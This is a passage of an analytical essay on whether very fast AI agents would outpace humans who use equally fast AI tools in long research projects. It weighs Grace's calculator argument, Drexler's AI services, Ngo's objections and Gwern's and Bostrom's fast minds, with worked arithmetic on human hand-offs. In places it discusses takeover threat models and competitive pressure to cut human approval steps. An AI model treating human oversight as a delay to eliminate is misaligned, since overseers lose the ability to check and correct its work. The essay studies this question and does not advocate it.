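# Fast AI agents: an advantage only in quick interaction, or also in scientific research?

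## The question, and the kinds of speed involved

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses each next action without waiting for a person. Companies already use such agents for software and research, and some forecasters expect later ones to think many times faster than people do. People disagree about where that speed would be useful. Some think it would matter mainly where a quick response is important, as in a negotiation or a cyberattack. Others think it would also matter in slow work, including science, because a long project involves a lot of thinking that has to happen in order.

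*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes a fictional AI company that runs 300,000 copies of its best model by September 2027. Each copy thinks about fifty times as fast as a human, so that among the copies "a year passes every week". These figures are guesses about the future. Suppose an AI that fast and a human scientist both start a research programme that would take the scientist five years. Would the AI have an advantage only in tasks decided within seconds, or would it also finish the programme years before the scientist? Would the answer change if the scientist also had a fast AI as a tool?

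### Agents, tools, and people with tools

A tool AI does a piece of work when a person asks and hands the result back. Later writers argue over the definition given by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whom *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes at length. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given the data. The tool then summarises the answer for its user, while the agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, since it scores several routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it.

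The same model can be a tool or an agent, so the difference is not one of intelligence. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, gives an example from the AI company Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, normally needs an operator at hand, because on a long problem it solves a part, then stops and waits for an answer or a further request. Carlini turned it into an agent by putting it inside a loop of a few lines that started a new session whenever the last one ended, with instructions to break the problem into pieces and work out what to do next.

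The moments at which Claude Code used to stop are hand-offs, points where work passes between AI and a person, who must read, judge or decide before it continues. Work with tool AI has a hand-off at the end of every piece. An agent's work may also have hand-offs, wherever its owners insist on approving a step, so the line between agent and tool depends partly on how far the work runs between hand-offs. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes what the person does at these points. A system without goals of its own might do almost the same cognitive labour as an agent, but someone has to look at the objective, decide what would serve it, and ask the system for that.

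The same essay explains why an agent should be compared with a human with tools, meaning a person who uses the best tool AI of the day, rather than with an unaided person. Human ability is a "moving target", because people keep acquiring better tools. In Grace's example, an agent that made pictures in late 2022 would have been far faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022, who had image generators. Comparing the agent with the artist of 2015 would credit it with everything that image generation contributes, with or without an agent in charge. If the agent thinks fifty times faster than people, so does the tool in this comparison, and the remaining difference is the person's own share of the work. Grace builds an argument about large tasks on this point, but the comparison is sound whether or not that argument succeeds.

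### Four things that people call speed

Reaction time is the delay between an event and the response to it. A system can react quickly without thinking, as the sensor that fires a car's airbag does. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the dangers of AI, lists "speed" among the strengths of a threatening system and explains it as fast reactions. A little later, the essay shifts to speed of thought when it remarks that an AI that took a year to decide what to do next would not be much of a threat, and invites the reader to imagine one that performs any human cognitive task a hundred times faster.

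Speed now means serial speed, which is how fast one line of thought advances when each step needs the result of the step before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) introduces the subject with Sudoku. A solver can fill many blanks independently in an easy puzzle, but in a hard one each blank depends on others, so the solver must work through a long chain of deductions. *AI 2027* assumes that humans think at about ten words a second, so one of its fast AI copies would get through about 500 words a second in a single train of thought.

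Parallel labour is many workers, or many AI copies, working at the same time on separate pieces of a task. Thirty teachers can mark a pile of exam papers about thirty times as fast as one. Philosophers distinguished faster individual work from parallel labour before there were AI agents. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of a chapter in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, separates a "speed superintelligence", which does what a human does but faster, from a "collective superintelligence", which consists of many smaller intellects and is especially good at tasks that can be divided into pieces.

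In Carlini's project, sixteen agents worked in parallel to write a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were still failing, because each agent could pick a different one. Then they moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which Carlini calls "one giant task". Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no better than one. Carlini got them moving again by having an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files and leaving a random remainder to the new one, so that different agents could find different bugs. Whether a job has to be done serially therefore depends partly on how someone divides it.

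Finally, an agent can work around the clock, including nights and weekends. If a tool returns a result at six in the evening, a person may not start the next step until nine the next morning, while an agent starts it within a minute. A week has 168 hours and a normal working week has 40, so an agent that thinks no faster than a person still works about four times as many hours. People can make up some of the difference by working in shifts, as the exhausted human researchers in *AI 2027* do.

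These quantities multiply, and it is easy to lose track of which one a forecast is using. The 300,000 copies in the scenario, at fifty times human speed, do the work of 15 million people, not counting the extra hours from working through the night. But a single line of thought is only fifty times faster than a human's.

### Ten steps in a row

Suppose the scientist's five-year programme consists of ten steps, each taking half a year, or 1,000 working hours. Each step needs the result of the one before, and none can be split. The steps are pure thought, with no experiments to wait for. Few sciences are like that, but the simplification isolates the effect of serial speed. The programme takes the scientist 10,000 hours. An agent with fifty times the serial speed needs 20 hours for each step and 200 for the whole programme.

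Fifty copies that think at human speed can together do as much thinking per hour as the one fast agent. But while one copy works on step one, the other forty-nine have nothing useful to do, because step two depends on the result of step one. The same is true at every later step, so the chain takes 10,000 hours, as it would for one copy alone.

| Who does the work | Ten dependent steps | Ten independent pieces |
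|---|---|---|
| One worker at human speed, 40 hours a week | 5 years | 5 years |
| Fifty copies at human speed, 40 hours a week | 5 years | 6 months |
| One agent at human speed, round the clock | 14 months | 14 months |
| One agent at fifty times human speed, 40 hours a week | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| One agent at fifty times human speed, round the clock | 8 days | 8 days |

The idle copies could try working ahead by guessing the results of earlier steps. If every step had two possible outcomes, two copies could start on step two immediately, one for each possible outcome of step one, and four could start on step three. All ten steps would then finish in half a year, but this would require 1,023 copies. With ten possible outcomes per step, it would require more than a billion. And the result of a research step is seldom one that someone could have listed beforehand.

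Liu and colleagues define the distinction between parallel and serial problems precisely by treating a computation as a circuit, with a width (how much happens at once) and a depth (how many layers must follow one another). A problem is parallel if some circuit solves it with a width that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of that size. Otherwise it is inherently serial. One can often make a circuit shallower by making it exponentially wider, as the guessing copies did. Liu and colleagues assume, as is widely believed, that some problems with reasonably fast solutions are inherently serial. They also point out that the definition concerns the worst case, so a parallel method may still solve most of the instances that come up in practice, or reach an approximate answer that is good enough. We therefore cannot use the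 mathematics alone to prove that a particular research programme is inherently serial. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) does argue that new insights in science must come one after another, and that adding agents cannot compress the sequence, but this claim needs evidence from science.

Extra copies help even where the work is largely sequential, because several attempts at one step make it more likely that one succeeds early. *AgentRxiv* (2025) compared one automated laboratory, in which AI agents run experiments and write papers, with three such laboratories that worked in parallel and shared their results. The three reached each level of accuracy on their research task in less elapsed time. But they wrote 120 papers to reach 79.8 percent, while the single laboratory wrote 40 and reached 78.2 percent, and some of the extra effort went into near-identical experiments. Economists call this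 waste "stepping on toes" and represent it with a parameter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the rate of AI progress using research effort raised to a power λ. When λ is below one, doubling the parallel effort less than doubles the rate. If λ were one half, fifty times the effort would make progress about seven times as fast.

### When a lead is decisive

A human with tools could work through the same ten steps. The tool does the thinking for each step in 20 hours, as the agent would, but each step also needs a hand-off, in which the person reads the result, judges it and decides what to ask for next. If a hand-off takes *h* hours, the programme takes 10 × (20 + *h*) working hours, against 200 for the agent. With two-hour hand-offs, the person finishes in 220 hours, 10% longer than the agent. With 200-hour hand-offs, about five working weeks each, the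 person takes 2,200 hours, eleven times as long as the agent. Much of the disagreement about fast agents is about how long hand-offs last in real work, how many there are, and whether anything else is slower still.

An agent that finishes a tenth sooner is somewhat better, but it has a decisive advantage only if its lead is so large that humans with tools cannot stay competitive at the task. This is a more modest notion than the "decisive strategic advantage" in Bostrom's book, a lead big enough to dominate the world. No single ratio marks the boundary, because speed matters more in some tasks than in others. A translator who takes a tenth longer can keep customers by charging a little less, but an inventor who files for a patent a day after a rival may get nothing. Even without a decisive advantage, Grace allows, agents only mildly more competent than people with tools might still displace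 those people, just more slowly.

Forecasts of technological change depend on which of these cases is the usual one in research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, assumes that AI research effort grows in line with the number of AI researchers running, and treats extra computing power as a way to run more of them. This measures parallel labour, but not how soon a series of discoveries could be completed when each depends on the one before. The size of AI's speed lead also affects who stays in charge of the work. If people with tools can nearly keep pace, an organisation loses little by keeping them, and Grace expects any loss of human control to be slower and easier to prevent. With a lead of eleven to one, every hand-off to a person would be a delay that competitors have reason to cut.

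## Katja Grace's argument from the calculator

In an August 2022 essay, Grace suggests that in large, important tasks a person with tools may lose very little time to hand-offs. The essay lists gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. In outline, that argument is that people will build superhuman systems that pursue goals, that the goals will probably be bad, and that the systems will then take control of the future. The last step requires the systems to be much more capable than the people they would have to overpower. Grace doubts that they would have such a lead over people who use AI themselves.

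Grace argues that because people keep getting better tools, it is unclear whether agents will ever have an overwhelming advantage in important tasks. If people and agents have the same AI, any lead the agents have must come from agency itself, and Grace lists three ways that could help.

### What an agent might have that a tool lacks

There might be no equivalent tool. Developers train AI systems rather than designing every part of them, and training a system to have certain abilities might always produce an agent. People would then have to use the agent or do without those abilities.

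An agent also has information about the purpose of the whole task. A tool that carries out only one part usually lacks it, so its choices may suit the final goal less well. For example, an AI running a whole study of heart disease can take special care, when cleaning the data, over errors that would change the conclusion, while a tool asked only to clean the data may treat every error alike.

Finally, people use an ability of their own mind more smoothly than they use a tool. Someone who can multiply quickly in their head will do it more easily and more often than someone who has to get out a calculator. Grace expects this difference to persist with AI.

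Grace says only that the missing tool and the knowledge of the final goal "may or may not matter much". The rest of the argument is about the smoother interface. This is a weakness, because if either of the other advantages turned out to be large, agents could have a big lead in science however convenient the tools were.

### Getting out the calculator

Grace thinks that a smooth interface matters more for tasks that are brief, fast and unimportant. People who are good at mental arithmetic probably buy cheaper groceries, and they can make more use of Fermi estimates (rough calculations from round guesses). But Grace guesses that they are not much better at large financial choices. For one big decision, getting out a calculator is worth the effort, and the delay is very short compared with the time the decision takes anyway.

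Grace gives no figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. If it takes 20 seconds to find a calculator and type in the numbers, and 10 seconds to do the sum either way, a shopper who compares the prices of two packets mentally needs 10 seconds, and one who uses a calculator needs 30. Many shoppers who needed a calculator would skip the sum, and would sometimes buy the more expensive packet. But if the same two people each spend 20 hours choosing a mortgage, getting out the calculator once adds less than 0.03% to the time. Neither of them will skip the sum to save 20 seconds, because too much money depends on it.

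More generally, if a task takes time *T* without delays, and a person reaches for a tool *n* times with a delay of *d* each time, the task takes *T* + *nd*. The person with the tool therefore takes 1 + *nd*/*T* times as long as someone without the delays.

| Task | Time without delays | Uses of the calculator | Total delay | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery sum | 10 seconds | 1 | 20 seconds | 200% |
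| Mortgage | 20 hours | 1 | 20 seconds | 0.03% |
| Mortgage | 20 hours | 100 | 33 minutes | 3% |
| Mortgage | 20 hours | 3,600 | 20 hours | 100% |
| Mortgage | 20 hours | 7,200 | 40 hours | 200% |

In the last row, the person needs a sum every ten seconds and is exactly as badly off as the shopper. So a task's length does not by itself protect people with tools. They are safe if the number of hand-offs grows much more slowly than the length of the task. That is plausible for a mortgage but less obvious for a five-year research programme.

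Each part of Grace's essay ends with a sketch of how the world might look if the gap it describes is real. In this part's sketch, agents have substantial advantages at some tasks, such as rapid interaction with humans and quickly changing strategic situations, but tool AI does most of the work in one-off large tasks "such as advanced science". Grace does not offer this as a forecast. She concludes only that the gap between agents and humans with tools is "conceivably" small for large, important tasks.

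Grace claims that people with tools could be at only a small disadvantage to agents, and that other considerations, such as trust, could then decide who gets the work. Employing an agent is risky because nobody understands such systems well enough to be sure what they value or how they will behave in a given case. If an agent would finish a project only slightly sooner, an employer who cares about trustworthiness might well prefer a person with tools.

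### What has to be true of the work

The argument works only if there are few hand-offs. In the mortgage example, the person knows in advance what to calculate, gets a number and carries on. Research involves a few big decisions, such as which problem to work on, and many small ones, such as whether an odd measurement is worth a second look. A scientist who wants to make all the small decisions personally will face a hand-off at each one. Letting the tool make them avoids this, but a tool that works for weeks and chooses its own next steps is effectively an agent. Scientists therefore lose the least time to hand-offs when they use their tools most like agents.

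The argument also holds only if the person's own thinking is not the slow part, and here the calculator is a poor model of advanced AI. Both people in the example think about their mortgage for 20 hours, at the same speed, and the calculator replaces only the sums. An AI agent would do the other thinking as well. If it thought fifty times as fast as a person, it would finish in 24 minutes. Someone with an equally fast tool, who handed over 18 of the 20 hours of thinking and kept two hours for weighing things up, would need about 2 hours and 22 minutes, about six times as long, even if the hand-offs took no time.

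Grace recognises elsewhere in the essay that thinking time can limit how fast work gets done. In discussing "headroom", the room to do a task better than humans do it, Grace includes tasks where doing the work twice as fast is twice as good and where thinking is the bottleneck among those that probably have a lot of it. One of the essay's sketches has a brief golden age of science, but it is lightning fast only in fields where thinking was the bottleneck, which excludes medicine. Grace does not connect these remarks with the calculator. In such a golden age, people with tools could keep up only by handing over nearly all of the thinking.

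The remaining premise is that tools keep pace with agents. Image generators support it, since artists could use them as tools almost as soon as they worked well. But a company might keep its fastest systems for its own agents and sell a slower tool, or release the tool some months later. Such a delay would matter more as agents got faster. In the *AI 2027* scenario, where the AI copies do a year of thinking every week, they would do about four years of thinking during a one-month delay.

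Grace also has a reason, independent of tools, to doubt that one superhuman agent would race ahead in science. Big technical achievements come from large groups of people who build on each other's work. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his ability. On this view, a single agent somewhat cleverer than any human might save a good deal of effort on one project, but it would not replace whole professions. Grace accepts that a large set of AI systems could still make great progress, so this good argument against a lone agent is weak when applied to a company that can run hundreds of thousands of fast copies.

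### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made an older version of the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each of which performs a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some of these services develop new ones, so the collection can in time cover any task people want done. Drexler sees little practical reason for people who want a car driven or a theorem proved to build an all-purpose agent that modifies itself and pursues its own goals in the world.

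Drexler divides tasks in much the same way as Grace. He calls missile guidance and financial trading tactical tasks, where fast decisions are so valuable that competition will push people to give AI direct control. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and are less urgent, and it is often unclear what would count as the best outcome. Drexler argues that people can benefit from AI in these decisions without giving up control, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. He expects senior decision-makers to insist on keeping this authority.

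Drexler's example is US nuclear strategy. Planners have revised it over decades, yet it provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at very short notice. People can deliberate slowly about a policy and still execute it quickly. He adds that a leader who had to choose in a hurry could glance down a list of good options and follow a gut feeling. Here he is more optimistic about people than Grace, whose sketch gives agents the advantage in quickly changing strategic situations. Drexler thinks events that require a complete change of strategy at superhuman speed will be rare, especially if leaders have had superb advice beforehand.

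He also describes how people could design machines in a process with few hand-offs. An engineer explains in ordinary language what the machine should do. One part of the system turns the explanation into a technical specification, and another generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them and tries again. The engineer returns to discuss the proposals or change the requirements. In between, the system may go through thousands of candidates without consulting anyone. Drexler considers the engineer's involvement a source of value, since the purpose of the design is to give people what they want.

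How involved people would be in research is less clear. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), a response to Drexler's "comprehensive AI services", Richard Ngo writes that Drexler expects services to improve AI technology "usually with humans in the loop". Drexler himself distinguishes participation, guidance and monitoring. People who participate act inside the research process and can hold it up. People who guide it set objectives and assess results, and people who monitor it watch for danger and step in if necessary. Drexler thinks guidance and monitoring can happen outside the central loop without slowing it down. He considers participation optional in basic AI research, such as work on algorithms and training methods.

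Drexler expects people to be much more involved when AI research leads to real-world applications. In biomedical research, for example, the law often requires human oversight of treatments and of experiments on living subjects, and he counts that oversight as part of the task.

In his account of basic research, Drexler keeps AI research fast by letting it run without people. A collection of services that goes from one experiment to the next without waiting for a person is an AI agent by any ordinary definition, even if no single service has ambitious goals. Drexler gives reasons for doing without self-modifying agents with their own goals, but he gives no reason to think that scientists who approved every step could keep up with a research loop that did not wait for them.

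### Ngo's objections

Ngo agrees with much of this. He thinks AI services will probably be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system that can do nearly everything. But he doubts whether people would keep a role alongside the services, and whether separate services could compete with a unified agent.

On the first, he expects companies to remove people for the sake of efficiency. Once a chief executive cannot improve on one AI's strategic advice, or on how another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep one. The separate systems would then merge into one that makes the decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

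A chief executive in that position slows decisions down without improving them, as people eventually did in chess. Whether a scientist would be in the same position depends on the decision. When a company or laboratory is deciding what to aim for, the people in charge can contribute their own preferences, which even very good advice can't replace. Drexler's defence of human choice works well there, but it is much weaker when everyone has agreed on the goal and the question is which of two experiments to run next. A long research project has far more decisions of this second kind.

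Ngo also objects that many complex tasks do not divide cleanly, and he uses his own comments as an example. While writing them, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that he had formed through conversations and reading. This impression drew on a wide range of background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. He cannot see how one service would do the understanding and then pass it to another that writes essays. He does not object to an AI made of modules, but he expects that if people have to specify what each module does, or even understand it, the result will compete badly with a system that has learned its own internal divisions.

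Grace's calculator avoids this difficulty because a number is much easier to pass on than a half-formed theory. If an AI has spent the equivalent of six months on a problem, a scientist may need weeks to understand its thinking well enough to choose a sensible next step, and a short summary may leave out the detail that matters. Hand-offs in research could therefore be slow as well as numerous. This also gives more weight to an advantage that Grace mentions only briefly, the agent's ability to make every choice with the final goal in view.

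Drexler answers part of this. He argues that a unified agent would have to do the same kinds of work as the services and somehow coordinate it, even if it all happened inside one opaque system. This is a fair reply if the comparison is between one large AI and many small ones. But services can pass information to each other at computer speed, and the delay comes when the information has to go through a person, who reads no faster than before.

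### If AI keeps getting faster

One detailed reply to Grace, published later in 2022, goes through the essay's objections but does not discuss the calculator. Its main claim on this part of the case is that people will keep building more capable AI, whatever the first slightly superhuman systems can do. Some goals, such as preventing all diseases, are extremely difficult. Competition makes other goals harder over time. An AI that is good at placing advertisements might win an election for one party, but once the other party has one too, both need something better. Eventually, the reply argues, people will want things so difficult that any AI able to achieve them could also disempower humanity.

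The reply also gives less weight than Grace does to the difference between agents and tools. If an AI only suggests plans and people carry them out, the AI and the people together still pursue a goal, and a plan can have terrible side effects whoever executes it. That is a reasonable answer to someone who feels safe because the AI is only a tool. But it does not establish how much sooner an agent would finish the work, and if tools improve along with agents, as Grace supposes, growing capability alone does not create a gap between them.

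Growing speed does increase the disadvantage of using a tool, however, because the person's part of the work does not get faster. In the best case for the person with the tool, they hand over all 20 hours of thinking about the mortgage and lose only the 20 seconds it takes to ask. If the AI thinks fifty times as fast as a human, the thinking takes 24 minutes and asking adds a little over 1%. At a thousand times human speed, the thinking takes 72 seconds and asking adds 28%. At 7,200 times human speed, the thinking takes ten seconds, so the person with the tool takes three times as long as the agent, the same ratio as for the shopper with the calculator.

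## The reply from serial speed

The main reply to Grace starts from the fact that better tools do not make the person who uses them any faster. The project still has to wait for a person at every hand-off. Research is a long series of thoughts, most of which depend on earlier ones, so a faster thinker shortens every step. If that is right, an agent's speed should be at least as useful in a five-year project as in a quick exchange.

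Gwern's essay *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* takes the argument to its limit. As tools get faster, the total time for a task approaches the time the person's own part takes, so further improving the tools hardly helps.

Gwern is answering two people who expected tools to remain competitive with agents. Karnofsky seemed to doubt that competition would force the users of tool AI to switch to agents. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, argued that specialised machines would easily beat any general intelligence in the marketplace. Gwern can accept Szabo's point about specialised machines, because an agent can use them too. Grace made the comparison fairer by giving the person the same AI as the agent, and Gwern also gives the agent the same tools as the person. Gwern argues that once an agent is even slightly better than a person at using those tools, the economic reasons that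 favoured tools become reasons to replace the person.

The strength of this last step depends on the pressure to finish early. A laboratory that gains little from having a result in March rather than June can keep its scientists, and may prefer to if it does not trust the agent. So Gwern's argument establishes that a gap in speed will open, but how much closing it is worth depends on the work.

### Bostrom's fast minds

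The best-known version of the idea is the "speed superintelligence" in Bostrom's 2014 book. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes the passage, in which an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

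The figures are about right if the emulation never rests. Four hours at 10,000 times human speed is 40,000 hours of thinking, or four and a half years. Eight hours at a million times human speed is a little over 900 years.

Events in the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. Bostrom imagines it watching a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet over several hours, though about an hour and a quarter would be more accurate, since a cup falls a metre in under half a second. If a person took 15 minutes to answer a question, the emulation could do 2,500 hours of thinking in the meantime, more than a working year. Even at fifty times human speed, it could do twelve and a half hours of thinking.

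Bostrom's example assumes that each of the AI's thoughts is as useful as a human expert's. That is true of an emulation of a good physicist, which thinks as well as the original but faster, but it has to be shown for other kinds of AI. A language model may write quickly and still need many more steps to reach the same result, or never reach it.

The thousand years are also the work of one mind, while science is the work of a great many. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans because of discoveries that other people made, shared and saved up. On this view, a thousand years of one person's thinking might add rather little.

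Grace's figures for the Manhattan Project come to perhaps 300,000 person-years. An emulation that did a thousand person-years of work a day would need about 300 days to do the same amount, even if all of it could be done by thinking, and most of it could not. An emulation running round the clock at fifty times human speed would do about 210 working years of labour per year, so it would need more than 1,400 years. An agent of that speed would therefore need many colleagues to match a big project.

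However, Grace's example does not count against an AI that starts with the contents of the world's libraries. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at drawing on humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating with each other. In an experimental science, an agent may still lack some knowledge that nobody has written down, such as habits people pick up by working alongside others. Such knowledge probably matters less in theoretical work.

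### A year of thinking in forty hours

Suppose that a project needs 2,000 hours of human thinking, about one working year, and that an AI thinks fifty times as fast as a person and just as well. An agent working alone needs 40 hours. A person with an equally fast tool needs 40 hours of AI thinking plus the time for hand-offs. If each hand-off takes 15 minutes, 20 of them add five hours and the project takes 45. With 2,000 hand-offs, one for every hour of human thinking, they add 500 hours and the project takes 540, or 13.5 times as long as with the agent alone.

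| Speed of the AI | Agent alone | Person with tool, 20 hand-offs | Person with tool, 200 hand-offs | Person with tool, 2,000 hand-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 200 hours | 205 hours | 250 hours | 700 hours |
| 50 times human | 40 hours | 45 hours | 90 hours | 540 hours |
| 500 times human | 4 hours | 9 hours | 54 hours | 504 hours |

The last column shows Gwern's limit. The person's 500 hours make up 71% of the project when the AI is ten times as fast as a human, 93% at fifty times, and 99% at 500 times. Increasing the AI's speed from fifty to 500 times that of a human cuts the agent's time to a tenth, but saves the person with the tool only 36 hours out of 540.

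The column for 20 hand-offs fits Grace's view of large tasks. When the AI thinks 50 times as fast as a human, the person takes only an eighth longer than the agent, a difference few employers would notice. But at 500 times human speed, the person takes more than twice as long as the agent with the same 20 hand-offs. So the dispute is largely about how many hand-offs research needs, and the number people can make without falling far behind the agent shrinks as AI gets faster.

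Doctoral supervision suggests an answer somewhere in the middle. A student who meets a supervisor for an hour a week has about 50 meetings in a working year. An AI agent fifty times as fast would do the year's work in 40 hours, and the 50 hours of meetings would bring the total to 90 hours, or 2.25 times as long as the agent would take alone. Weekly meetings are enough because students make most of the small decisions themselves, as an agent would.

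The gap widens because people work only part of the day. An agent that runs day and night finishes its 40 hours of work in under two days. Someone who works 40 hours a week and has to make 2,000 hand-offs needs thirteen and a half weeks, about 57 times as long. Someone with only 20 hand-offs can leave the tool working on a piece overnight, but would still need about a working week.

The person could supervise several projects at once, which is a good answer to part of this. With 20 hand-offs, the person is busy for only five of the 45 hours, so nine projects could run side by side, and a laboratory that cares about its total output would lose very little. Computing power need not be wasted either, because, as Gwern points out, a fast mind that has to wait for the outside world can switch to another task or slow itself down. But with 2,000 hand-offs, the person is busy for 500 of the 540 hours,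 so adding a second project would nearly double the time needed.

Running projects in parallel also doesn't make any one result arrive sooner, and later projects often depend on earlier ones. If ten of these projects must be done in sequence, the agent needs 400 hours, less than 17 days. The person with 2,000 hand-offs per project needs 135 working weeks, more than two and a half years.

Discoveries probably get harder as a field matures, so fifty times as much thinking would probably not produce fifty times as many, but human scientists face the same rising difficulty. If a series of theoretical results would take people fifty years, including a slow last decade, an equally good thinker at fifty times the speed could produce the same series in one year. Rising difficulty is a stronger objection where those fifty years would also have brought new instruments, new data and more people, because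 faster thinking does not supply these.

### What hand-offs are good for

So far, hand-offs have been treated only as delays. Gwern's essay is mostly about a case with no hand-offs, and it turns out badly. The case comes from *Dragon Ball Z*, a Japanese cartoon in which people can enter a sealed chamber where a year passes for every day outside. This 365-fold speed-up sounds ideal for a scientist with a hard problem.

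Gwern concludes that real people would find surprisingly few uses for the chamber. They would still age a year for every year of research inside. Nothing could go in or out until the year was over, so a researcher whose laptop broke, or who needed one answer by email, might have to wait for months. People who work without anyone to question them also pursue ideas that lead nowhere, make small mistakes that ruin the work, and reinvent things that are standard in another field. A group could catch some of these errors, but it could also talk itself into the wrong approach.

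The most valuable uses Gwern finds are in competition. A hedge fund, for example, could send its analysts in for a year of concentrated research and have the results the next day. The research is slow and careful and requires no quick reactions, but it is valuable because the fund finishes it before its rivals do. Such cases count against the idea that speed gives a decisive advantage only in rapid exchanges.

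An AI on a fast computer escapes many of the chamber's drawbacks. It does not age, and it can use the internet, although at 365 times human speed a web page that loads in one second would take the equivalent of six minutes. It can also consult people when the answer is worth the wait. Gwern suspects that critics who see little use for fast minds are picturing the sealed chamber. But Gwern thinks that the more concrete a field is, the less it gains from fast minds, since nobody can run a drug trial on patients from inside the chamber. An AI with an internet connection would still have to wait for the patients to respond.

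Like the lone researcher in the chamber, an agent that thinks for the equivalent of a year between conversations with people can go a long way in the wrong direction. Unlike the researcher, it could have other agents question it at its own speed, but copies of one model may share the same blind spots.

Some programmers now see value in people's slowness for this reason. *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (Willison, 2026) quotes Mario Zechner, who created a framework for coding agents. Zechner writes that people and agents both make mistakes, but a person cannot produce 20,000 lines of code in a few hours, which limits how many mistakes one person can add in a day. A large team of agents has no such limit, so its errors pile up much faster.

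Whether these errors matter depends on how soon they are found. In the 2,000-hour project, each attempt takes the agent 40 hours. If a reliable test shows at the end of each attempt whether it has succeeded, and each attempt has an independent probability *q* of success, the agent needs 1/*q* attempts on average, or 40/*q* hours. A person who makes 2,000 hand-offs and always succeeds the first time takes 540 hours. The agent matches this on average if *q* is 7.4%, so it can fail more than nine times out of ten. To match a person who makes only 20 hand-offs and takes 45 hours, the agent has to succeed 89% of the time.

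Where a quick and reliable test exists, then, a fast agent can make up for many careless mistakes by trying again. This is true of software with good tests and of mathematics when a computer can check the proof. Without such a test, more attempts only give people more candidates to examine, and the hand-offs return. Trying again also doesn't help if the attempts are not independent. An agent that has misunderstood the problem may fail the same way every time.

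### How fast current models are

The fifty in these examples is an assumption. Language models produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Commercial models in 2025 commonly wrote around 100 tokens a second, or 4,500 words a minute, though speeds varied a good deal between models and providers. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute and read silently at about 240, so a model producing 4,500 words a minute writes thirty times as fast as a person talks and about nineteen times as fast as a person reads.

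Neither comparison is quite with human thought, which *AI 2027* assumes runs at ten words a second. A model writing 75 words a second is only seven and a half times as fast as that, and it would have to write about 670 tokens a second to be fifty times as fast. The human figure is a guess, since much of human thinking is not in words. The choice of baseline changes the model's estimated speed advantage by a factor of four.

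A model can write quickly and still take a long time to solve a problem, because many current models reason at length before they answer. At 100 tokens a second, a model takes ten minutes to write 60,000 tokens of reasoning. That is six times as fast as a person who would need an hour for the problem, but it gives no advantage over someone who would need ten minutes.

The useful quantity is therefore the time a person would need for a step divided by the time the AI needs, including its false starts. Suppose an AI has fifty times the raw speed of a person but needs five times as much thinking for each step. It is then effectively ten times as fast, so the first row of the table applies. With 2,000 hand-offs, the person with the tool takes 3.5 times as long as the agent, rather than the 13.5 times that would apply if the AI were effectively fifty times as fast. Worse thinking narrows the gap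 between agents and people with tools because the agent has more thinking to do. If an AI never has the idea that a step requires, its speed doesn't help with that step.

AI can already do some of the thinking in biomedical research quickly. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, by Blekhman, describes two systems, Co-Scientist from Google DeepMind and Robin from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. Both did in hours what would normally take a research team weeks or months of reviewing the literature, refining hypotheses and interpreting data. Robin's result was a possible drug for the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that blinds many people. If a team would have needed three 40-hour weeks for work that the system did in four hours, the system was thirty times as fast.

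Much of such a thirtyfold gain could come from parallel work rather than from faster progress on each line of thought. Co-Scientist is made up of several agents, which can read different papers at the same time, and a literature review divides easily into pieces. As the title of the essay indicates, Blekhman does not expect such systems to speed up science as a whole yet.

An AI agent also spends time waiting for other software. *AI 50x Faster, Bottlenecked by Human Tools*, which advises people who build systems for agents, recommends tools so fast that a millisecond counts as a long wait, to keep delays too short for people to notice from canceling the benefit of a faster model. One of its examples is a file system that makes a separate working copy in less than a millisecond, so an agent can try something and discard it if it fails. In another, agents share the stored results of their internal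 calculations instead of sending each other text, which cuts delays by a factor of three or four. Engineers can remove these delays without making people any faster, and the improvements would help a person's tools as much as an agent's.

### How much a person can check at once

The best hope for people with tools is to let the AI do a great deal between hand-offs. The example made this look easier than it is, because every hand-off took 15 minutes, however much work it covered. If the number of hand-offs falls from 2,000 to 20, the work the person has to judge in those 15 minutes grows from the equivalent of one hour of human thinking to a hundred hours.

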